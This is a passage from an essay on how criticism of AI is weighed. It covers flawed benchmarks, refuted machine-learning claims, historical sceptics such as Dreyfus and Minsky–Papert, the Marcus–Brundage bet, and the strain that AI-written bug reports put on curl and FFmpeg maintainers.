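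OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of unfair tests and leakage, and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It checked SWE-bench Pro for leakage and reported that it was rarer and milder there, but did not report auditing the tests. Both benchmarks take their tasks and tests from the histories of software projects, so SWE-bench Pro was likely to have unfair tests too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on LessWrong, began the day after the recommendation. One participant had audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and told the maintainers, but got no reply.

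OpenAI's recommendation to switch to SWE-bench Pro was a separate claim from its criticism of SWE-bench Verified, and it had much less evidence for the recommendation. The criticism remained true after the company withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI had said that SWE-bench Pro was not perfect, and developers who were about to release a model had to report something. Switching may have been an improvement, because less of SWE-bench Pro had leaked. The shares of broken tasks don't show which benchmark had the better tests, because one audit began with problems that were hard for a particular model and the other screened the whole set. But developers could also have kept using SWE-bench Verified, with the 82 faulty problems removed and a warning about leakage, until somebody had examined SWE-bench Pro properly.

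In July, OpenAI named no replacement but said it hoped others would build benchmarks in which experienced programmers write the tasks specifically for testing models. This meets what Geuss called the weak demand for constructiveness, because OpenAI described what would answer the criticism without claiming that anyone had built it.

### FrontierMath and its corrected answers

The research organisation Epoch AI produced a replacement when it audited its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. On 11 May 2026, the page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of these flags were right, and promised new scores after people had checked the flags.

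Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on 12 June. Those 147 problems were 42% of the 350, so the first estimate had been too low. Faulty problems were harder to fix in Tier 4, the research-level set. Epoch removed 7 of the 19 there, but only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers.

*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary by the news aggregator Backlist, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. Both results would make sense if the errors had lowered every model's score to about the same degree. In that case, the old scores understated what models could do, but people who used them only to compare models were not badly misled.

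Epoch had two advantages over OpenAI. It controlled the benchmark, and when the answer key to a mathematics problem is wrong, the problem usually still has a right answer. Repairing a SWE-bench problem is harder, because someone has to write tests that accept every working fix, including ones nobody has thought of. Even with these advantages, Epoch published the criticism a month before the correction. During that month its readers had no better version of FrontierMath, but they knew not to rely on the old scores. They would have been worse off if Epoch had waited until the correction was ready.

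### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each article.

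Most articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a disputed concept, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Such checks matter because small differences are often luck. On 500 questions, a model with a true success rate of 80% can easily score anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

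The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score won't predict how well it handles large numbers.

The 53.4% is not the share of valid benchmarks, because a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its makers never argued that it does, and a bad argument would still have counted as evidence. The experts' answers also involved a good deal of judgement. Second reviewers checked 46 of the articles, and their agreement with the first reviewers was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for making better benchmarks, but their findings about the existing ones don't depend on it.

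Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined scores instead of articles. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unusable results, and compared how the other 48 rank the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and the two rankings should be more alike than those from a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark.

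The safety benchmarks often failed the first test. Many pairs of benchmarks for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content gave almost unrelated rankings, and some gave roughly opposite ones. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks agreed well with one another but mostly failed the second test, because a knowledge benchmark agreed with a reasoning benchmark about as closely as with another knowledge benchmark. Benchmarks that use a language model to judge the replies also tended to resemble one another, whatever they were supposed to measure.

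Desai and colleagues' most striking case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. The researchers found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. If a company advertises high BBQ accuracy as evidence of fairness, the score may therefore reflect how well its model reasons. The researchers also found that this accuracy is often the only bias score in companies' recent announcements.

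They have a rival theory of what BBQ measures but no better test of bias. The theory is plausible, but their method can't establish it. They didn't allow for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. Because the safety benchmarks agree only weakly, a buyer can't treat one bias score as a substitute for another. The weak agreement doesn't prove that any of the benchmarks is bad, since "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things.

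### Weak baselines and too few runs

Papers in machine learning often claim that a new method beats an older one, called the *baseline*. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that conferences should make room for refutations, lists several such claims that failed. One prize-winning paper from 2022 proposed a way to train models without exposing private data. Carlini and others replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive one, and that a standard method beat it. In another case, a new training procedure had outperformed a well-known one, but its inventors had tuned the well-known one badly. A critic can show this just by running the baseline with better settings, which leaves the new method's score unchanged but removes its lead.

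A comparison can also go wrong when both methods have good settings. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, for example by playing a video game, and luck matters so much that the same program may do much better or worse if researchers train it again from scratch. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked at a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most papers reported results from only three or five training runs. The papers usually averaged each program's scores on each game and compared programs by the median of these averages.

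Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known programs 100 times each, then drew small samples from these runs to see what the papers might have reported with different luck. The medians varied so much that a dependable comparison would have needed 50 to 100 runs. The paper on one of the programs, CURL, had reported a better result than that of an older program, DER, but it had used the highest of several scores, which gives a higher figure than the usual method. When Agarwal and colleagues measured DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published figure, and their 100 runs strongly suggested that DER was the better program.

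They also supplied better methods, recommending that researchers report a range of plausible scores instead of a single figure and replace the median with the *interquartile mean*, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. It gives a more stable answer from few runs, and they published free software to calculate it. But their case against the Atari results rests on the median, calculated from many more runs, so it doesn't depend on the new measure. They did use ranges to re-examine results on other benchmarks and found that many claimed improvements could be luck, but statisticians had been calculating such ranges for decades.

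Agarwal and colleagues showed that the evidence for many claimed improvements was weak, but they warn that a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that there is no effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues later described this work as concluding that many of the programs were not the improvements their builders had claimed, which is a little too strong in most cases.

### Grid cells that the programmers put in

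The second refutation concerns a claim about why the brain has *grid cells*. These are nerve cells in mammals that each fire at points forming a triangular lattice across the space the animal moves through. Several groups trained artificial neural networks on *path integration*, which means tracking one's position from one's own speed and direction, and reported that units resembling grid cells appeared. This suggested that the brain has grid cells because it has to solve the same problem.

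*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most of them learned to estimate their position to within ten centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells. The method favoured the claim, because the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before and counted a network as a possible success if even one unit looked enough like a grid cell.

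Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the programmers had the network output its position. Networks that output plain coordinates didn't develop grid cells. Grids appeared reliably only when each output unit had to respond strongly at one place and negatively in a ring around it, with a particular mathematical shape. The outputs were supposed to imitate *place cells*, which fire at certain locations, but real place cells have no such negative ring. The width the programmers chose for the outputs also fixed the spacing of the grid. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete explains that if programmers relax any of these requirements, the networks usually produce no grid cells but still solve the task.

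The refutation is strong because it needs only the networks that could path-integrate and had no grid cells, each of which is a counterexample to the claim that learning the task is enough to produce grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had some hypotheses about what else a network would need, but no working model to replace the ones they criticised. Fiete co-authored such a model a year later, and *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites it. Other builders also used the criticism. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) cites it in explaining why its own network has the necessary constraint built in.

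*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, still describes grid cells as arising naturally in networks that learn path integration. Its examples include networks whose outputs have the disputed negative ring. The two sides agree that some networks trained on path integration produce grid cells, and disagree partly about whether a result that depends on such an output counts as natural. The results from the 11,000 networks don't resolve that question, but they do show that path integration alone rarely produces a grid.

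### Model collapse and the data that researchers threw away

In the dispute over *model collapse*, the critics had to try an alternative before they could show that the original claim was wrong. As AI systems fill the internet with text and pictures, companies will train new models partly on the output of old ones. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and others, along with several conference papers, promoted the view that this would make models degrade quickly and drastically. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in those papers each new model was trained only on the output of the one before it. They compare this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on GPT-4's output. When critics trained models on a mixture of real and generated data instead, the models degraded little or not at all.

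Kazdan and some of his co-authors did this critical work themselves, so their account of the dispute comes from one side. They accept that collapse follows if each model learns only from the previous one's output, and they don't accuse the original researchers of experimental mistakes. They object to applying that result to future models, whose builders will presumably keep the real data they already have.

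A critic could have made this objection without doing any experiments, by pointing out that nobody plans to discard existing internet data. That would have shown that the forecast was badly supported, but it might still have been right, because training on a mixture of real and synthetic data could have caused the same collapse more slowly. Somebody had to train models on such a mixture to find out. The critics therefore needed a more realistic experiment, but they didn't need a better way of building models.

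Their result depends on the mixture being realistic too. Suppose a company keeps its original data and adds an equal amount of generated data with each new model. After nine rounds, only a tenth of the data is real. If the company can store only a fixed amount and discards old data to make room, the real share may fall much further. Anyone who wants to revive the forecast would have to show that companies will do something like this and that the models then get worse.

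## Critics who reject a whole approach to AI

The critics of model collapse rejected one forecast about future systems. Other critics, like the sceptic who thinks no chatbot will ever be fit to advise parents, reject the way builders make their systems.

Like the firm, the sceptic says "never", so the firm could refute her with one chatbot that works, just as the tester could refute the firm with one conversation. Her evidence consists of failures by existing chatbots, and no number of these entails that the next one will fail too. She needs a reason to think they fail because of something that all such chatbots share.

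Sceptics often shift between three claims. "Chatbots have not done this" concerns existing systems. A fair test of the best ones is enough to support it, though the claim may be out of date within a year. To support "Chatbots can't do this without a change", the sceptic has to name the feature that causes the failures and show that they persist when builders enlarge or improve everything else. "Chatbots can't do this at all" covers systems that nobody has built, so it requires a proof or something nearly as general. It also requires a definition of "chatbot" fixed in advance, or the sceptic can dismiss any success as the work of something else.

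### Dreyfus on digital computers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made versions of all three claims in the 1960s. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had recruited him through his brother Stuart to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with the results. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, with little to show for it. He saw early success followed by unexpected difficulties everywhere he looked.

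Dreyfus thought the problem was that digital computers need separate, unambiguous facts, while people often manage without them. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention until one of them matters. Dreyfus argued that a computer would never finish if it examined every possibly relevant fact, and that if it ignored some, it would sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

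He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Can people program it on a digital computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, trial and error in a maze | Yes |
| Non-formal | Real translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | No |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess, go | Only to a small extent |

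Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but nobody knew the equations, and solving them would take far too long. He also granted that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get. He still concluded that the limit was near, and that real progress in the second and fourth areas would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort". As an alternative in the meantime, he recommended that people do the judging and leave the calculating to machines.

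Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied furiously in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated the claim that a limit exists somewhere from the claims that research had stagnated and that the limit was close. He said the first claim is no use to researchers unless somebody tells them where the limit is. In his view, the argument about horses shows only that a computer would sometimes do worse than some human, as every human does. He also complained that Dreyfus had no measure of progress, relied on old papers, took no account of how small the early computers were, and concluded that a problem was insoluble whenever one algorithm failed.

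Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence of a claim about what programs have not yet done, but Papert answered with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus had misjudged the limits of what computers could do. If it wasn't, Dreyfus was denying only that computers would play superbly, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluded.

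In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus gave more weight to the body, which he thought people need in order to recognise what matters in a situation. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Digital computers now also translate ordinary prose and recognise distorted patterns, mostly with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

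Dreyfus was right about what the programs of 1965 had not done. He also had some idea of what was missing, since he noted that people learn non-formal activities from examples. His evidence supported the claim that computers could not do these things without some change, but he was mistaken about which change, because he blamed the digital computer for a fault in the programs people were writing for it.

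### What the perceptron theorems proved

The Dreyfus brothers later wrote that early AI had two schools. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other took learning as its model and used statistics. The best-known machine of the second school was Frank Rosenblatt's *perceptron*, an early neural network. Its most damaging critics were Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky, whose evidence was much stronger than Hubert Dreyfus's examples.

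A perceptron applies many simple detectors to a picture. Each detector outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that if each detector sees only a region of limited width, no choice of weights will let the perceptron tell in every case whether a figure is connected (all in one piece).

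The proof needs only four figures. Each has three long horizontal lines, one above another, with a short stroke at each end that joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is separate, and if both go down, the top line is. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is in one piece. The lines are too long for any detector to cover both ends.

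Let S be the perceptron's total minus its threshold, so that it answers "connected" when S is positive. Moving the left stroke changes S by the same amount whatever the right stroke does, because no detector sees both. It follows that:

S(down, down) = S(down, up) + S(up, down) − S(up, up)

To classify the three figures on the right correctly, the perceptron needs the first two values to be positive and the third to be zero or less. S(down, down) must then be positive, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected, and no amount of training can change this.

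This "cannot at all" claim holds for an exactly defined class of machines. Minsky and Papert extended it to perceptrons whose detectors each look at a limited number of points. It doesn't apply to networks with more layers of units between the detectors and the final sum. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

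Many readers thought Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that people, like simple perceptrons, can't see at a glance whether a complicated figure is connected, and that the simple perceptron was only a first step. But researchers didn't yet have a good way to train several layers. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had already switched to other methods in about 1966 because it couldn't solve this problem and was running out of money, so the book can't explain the whole decline of the field.

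By the mid-1980s researchers could train networks with more than one layer. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, discusses a small one that learned, after 2,232 repetitions, to tell whether two inputs, each a one or a zero, were different. A one-layer perceptron can't do this. Papert grants that *Perceptrons* misled readers by suggesting that one-layer machines were the heart of the field. He also admits that he felt some hostility and worried that neural networks were wasting research money. But he says that he and Minsky wanted to find out which tasks such machines are good for, and that more than half the book is about what they can do. He still thought people exaggerated the power of the new networks. Today's image classifiers and language models are networks with many layers.

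The theorem remains true, but readers were wrong to extend it to all neural networks. They made the mistake Papert had found in Dreyfus, treating the failure of one design as the failure of every design. A proof that a simple system fails applies to a more complex one only if the cause of the failure is still present. The perceptron combines information from the two ends of the figure only by adding it. Another layer can respond to combinations of the two, which removes the cause.

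### Lighthill's advice to a funding council

The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. He saw a future for practical automation and for computer models of the brain, but not for the work that was supposed to connect them, especially building robots. He argued that researchers had achieved far less than they had promised, partly because of the *combinatorial explosion*, the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. Papert's numbers for board games illustrate this. Checkers has about 7 legal moves per turn, which gives about 118,000 possible sequences of six moves, while chess has about 30, which gives about 729 million.

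John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied that AI was a subject in its own right and not a bridge between Lighthill's other two subjects. Researchers had also known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and much of their work was an attempt to get round it. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report. It recovered in the 1980s, when the government started a national computing programme in response to Japan's.

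Lighthill had good evidence that robots had not done what their builders promised. The combinatorial explosion also rules out programs that check every possibility, but not programs that find a way to ignore most of them. Because he was advising a council on how to spend its money, he had to show that the money would do more good elsewhere, not that intelligent robots were impossible. A record of disappointments supports that conclusion only if the other projects had better prospects.

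### Alchemy again

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi gave a talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to accept a prize that he and Benjamin Recht had won for a ten-year-old paper. He said that machine learning had become alchemy. Dreyfus had used the comparison to suggest that AI researchers would never reach their goal, just as alchemists never made gold. Rahimi credited the alchemists with making useful dyes, glass and medicines. He objected that researchers often couldn't explain why their methods worked or failed, and he thought this was not good enough for systems that affect people's health care.

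One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said that it speeds up training by keeping the distribution of those signals steady, and he asked for evidence of this.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers often get something to work before anyone has a theory of it, as they did with the steam engine. He recalled that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than a decade because they lacked theoretical guarantees, although the networks worked. He added that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of understanding, Rahimi should improve it.

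LeCun was demanding a replacement. The history he cited is a good reason to keep using methods that nobody can explain, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of them. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation that Rahimi had questioned. They added noise to networks with batch normalisation to make the signals less steady, and the networks still trained quickly. Rahimi had been right to doubt the explanation, and other people replaced it, while the technique worked as well as before.

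### An octopus and a sum

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't, in principle, learn what the text means, because meaning connects words with things outside language. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

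Bender and three co-authors, including Timnit Gebru, called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. They also warned about the environmental harm of large models and the prejudices in their training data, and those warnings don't depend on whether the models understand anything.

The 2020 paper also contains a claim that anyone can check. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early language model, to complete "Three plus five equals". It couldn't, and they expected any pure language model to fail too. That year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

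Builders can conclude that text contains more information about the world than Bender and Koller allowed. Their defenders can answer that getting a sum right isn't the same as understanding it. This may be true, but if no behaviour could count as understanding, the claim no longer predicts what models will fail to do. A parent could accept it and still not know whether to trust the chatbot about a dose. Many later models also learn from pictures, so an argument about training on text alone doesn't apply to them.

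### Marcus and LeCun in 2026

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks alone are unreliable, and that builders should combine them with explicit symbols and rules. This is a "cannot without change" claim. The prediction market page *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, on Manifold, lists his expectation that pure language models will still hallucinate (make things up), though "alternative architectures may do better".

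The word "pure" makes this criticism hard to judge, because many current systems let a language model run other programs or use them to check its work. When such a system succeeds, Marcus can say that its builders took his advice, and they can say that the success came mostly from the language model. To settle this, someone would have to remove the other programs and measure how much worse the system performs.

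Marcus's record against the boldest forecasters is good. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against this, with an investor willing to raise the stake to $10 million. In March 2026, the best model still scored only about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve.

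But that score soon proved not to be a lasting limit. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% on one using features OpenAI designed. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), Marcus disputed that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human abilities. The foundation wasn't claiming that it was. The two scores show very fast progress on one kind of task, but they don't settle whether Marcus is right about reliability.

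LeCun has meanwhile become a critic of the dominant approach himself. In September 2026 the French business magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate, because a language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for a thousand tokens and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand.

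The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Models that repair software often fix a mistake after a test fails. Their successes on long tasks show that e is very small or that many errors can be corrected. The argument therefore doesn't establish LeCun's conclusion, though the conclusion may be right for other reasons, such as how little a model learns about the physical world from text.

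After leaving Meta, he also founded a company to build an alternative, *world models*, which are systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. This shows that he is sincere and thinks world models are worth pursuing. But it hardly makes his negative claim more likely to be true, because he would have founded the company even if his arguments were wrong, as long as he believed them. For a reader who has already weighed those arguments, treating the company as further evidence would count them twice.

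Even if his approach succeeds, that might not vindicate his criticism of language models, because two ways of building an intelligent machine can both work, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly. Newton's and Einstein's theories, by contrast, predicted different orbits for Mercury, so they couldn't both be right. A working world model would support his criticism if it easily did what much larger language models kept failing to do, and if he could trace the difference to something language models lack. We would learn equally little about language models if his company failed.

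### Grading sceptics by their predictions

Dreyfus could check Simon's predictions because Simon had given a deadline, but Dreyfus himself said only that the boundary was near, which nobody could check in the same way. Marcus has been more willing to commit himself, and in 2022 he offered Musk a bet on what AI would be able to do. Musk didn't reply, though Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that supporters raised the pool to $500,000.

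Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do four of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing a sound legal brief and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

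Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage's side is a good bet only for someone more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Each man has promised to donate his sum whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Judges both men accept will decide the outcome, and they may count a task nobody has bothered to attempt if AI could do it at modest cost.

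Even if AI manages all six of the easier tasks, Brundage still needs it to manage two of the hardest four. For the proofs task, a system must convert all 20 papers correctly. If it had a 95% chance of getting each paper right, independently of the others, it would pass only 36% of the time.

The bet has almost fifteen months left to run. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are relevant to the video-game task, though those games are much simpler than most games people buy. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. This is impressive, but the bet calls for converting other people's proofs. The judges will decide whether anything an AI has produced deserves a Nobel Prize.

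The *Brier score* is a common way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Early on, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The table compares them with someone who gave him the 91% that his odds require.

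| | Brundage wins | Marcus wins |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 91% for Brundage | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Probability of 17% for Brundage | 0.69 | 0.03 |

One result can't show who is the better forecaster, since an event with a probability of 17% happens about one time in six. Showing that would take dozens of such predictions. Marcus also asks readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him from the bet.

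The bet also doesn't test Marcus's criticism of the approach. It covers AI systems of any design, so Brundage could win with the kind of hybrid that Marcus recommends. Marcus could also win just because language models took until 2029 to succeed, even if nothing about them had to change. A bet that tested his criticism would have to specify a language model with no added programs, a task he thinks such a model can't do at any size, and a date by which he would concede if the model had done it.

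## False, trivial and costly criticism

Unlike the judges of the bet between Marcus and Brundage, most people who have to decide whether a criticism is right never agreed to do the job, and they usually have other work to do.

The critic the chatbot firm hired never raised a false alarm, and nobody had to spend time checking her reports. Real reports are often wrong. Suppose a report is valid with probability p and takes t hours to check, and the builders would willingly spend up to v hours to get a valid one. They spend t on every report but gain v only from the valid ones, so their average gain per report is pv − t, and a report is worth having only if this is positive.

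If 5% of reports are valid and each takes 2 hours to check, the builders will spend 40 hours on average for each valid report they find. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if a valid report is worth more than 40 hours of their time. Finding a flaw that lets strangers take over people's computers is easily worth that, but finding a misspelt error message isn't.

Obviously invalid reports do less harm than this suggests. If the builders can recognise half of the invalid reports in ten minutes, the average checking time falls to about 1.1 hours, and v only has to exceed 23 hours. Invalid reports that look right waste the most time.

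### What happened to curl

Programs use the free software curl to transfer data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that about thirty billion copies exist. The project used to pay a bounty to people who reported security flaws, and in 2025 many of them began sending reports, written by a language model, of flaws curl didn't have. In July, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) put the share of genuine reports that year at about 5%. Three or four people looked at each report, often for half an hour or more each, so the figures in the example are realistic.

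AI was also finding real flaws. In his weekly letter of 13 December 2025, Stenberg counted six new reports, of which two were plainly "AI slop" and one was correct. People using AI tools had reported all three of the flaws then awaiting publication.

When reports take little time to write, a bounty makes even bad ones worth sending. Suppose the prize for a valid report is worth ten hours of the sender's time. A report that takes five hours to write is worth sending only if it has more than a 50% chance of being valid. If a model writes it in six minutes, a 1% chance is enough. But if only 1% of reports are valid, a valid one would have to be worth more than 200 hours to the people who check them for the checking to be worthwhile. The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026.

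The bad reports soon stopped as well. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to March, when reports became better and more frequent. The models had improved in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much ending the bounty contributed. But money can't have been the main reason people sent good reports, because they sent more after the bounty ended.

This didn't make life easier for the maintainers. In May, Stenberg counted more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025, and twelve confirmed flaws waiting for the next release (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). Someone had to write a repair and a public notice for each flaw. Stenberg was working more than ever, and for the first time his wife said she was worried about his hours. With a higher p, maintainers waste less time on false reports but spend more on repairs, and the formula leaves out repair time.

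In July the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in unlikely circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw the team had rated "high" since 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They would have missed it if they had kept ignoring reports.

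A report can also be true and still hardly worth the trouble. In late 2025 somebody found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that begins with a dot. The internet's directory of names doesn't allow such addresses, so an attacker would generally need some control of the victim's own environment to exploit the bug. The team fixed it on 8 December but declined to give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that hears such disputes. According to Stenberg, MITRE contacted the team about the case in February, May and June before agreeing with it. Both sides accepted that the bug was real, and the team had already fixed it, so the dispute was only about whether to list it. Listing matters because security staff around the world have to check and update their systems for every new entry, work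 that neither the reporter nor the team sees.

### FFmpeg and Google

FFmpeg is a free library for playing and converting video. Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use it, and volunteers write almost all of it. In autumn 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a security bug in its decoder for an old LucasArts format. The decoder is there to play the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game.

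The maintainers fixed the bug and then complained about it in public. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) reports that they asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to do the repairs. They wanted patches or money along with the reports. Google's disclosure rules made this demand more pressing, because Google announces that it has found a flaw within a week of reporting it and sets a 90-day deadline that applies whether or not anyone has written a patch. A company with paid staff can plan around such a deadline, but volunteers may have to give up their weekends. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* adds that many companies that depend on FFmpeg have resisted paying for it.

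There is a good case for reporting the bug anyway. An attacker can make a file in the thirty-year-old game's format and send it to someone whose software will open it, even if that person has never played the game. If Google's AI could find the flaw, an attacker's might too, so keeping quiet wouldn't have guaranteed that it stayed secret. Deadlines exist because some builders would otherwise leave flaws unfixed for years. And a company that learns of the flaw can switch off that decoder even if nobody writes a patch.

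The maintainers' complaint was about who should do the work. They didn't deny the flaw, and by repairing it they more or less conceded that Google's report was true, so "slop" was the wrong word for it. But they had a fair point, since Google profits from FFmpeg and has plenty of engineers who could write a patch. A student who finds the same bug and can't fix it should still report it. Stenberg similarly asks reporters for a patch if they can work one out, and says that one that gets 80% of the way still helps. He also asks for a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw, because otherwise the maintainers must write one themselves.

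AI has since made both easier to supply. When Anthropic scanned curl in November 2026, its findings came with reproducers and, in many cases, suggested patches. A few patches were almost exactly right, though most repairs still took human effort. Funding has been slower to come. The curl project kept serving paying customers during its month off, which should have encouraged worried companies to sign up, but none did. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that more volunteers can help with them. This gives attackers a little longer to use each flaw, and Stenberg admits that he sees no way to avoid this.

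Opponents of AI often advise him to ignore any report that involved AI. He rejects this too, because ignoring the reports would leave users with the flaws.

### An attack with a bug in it

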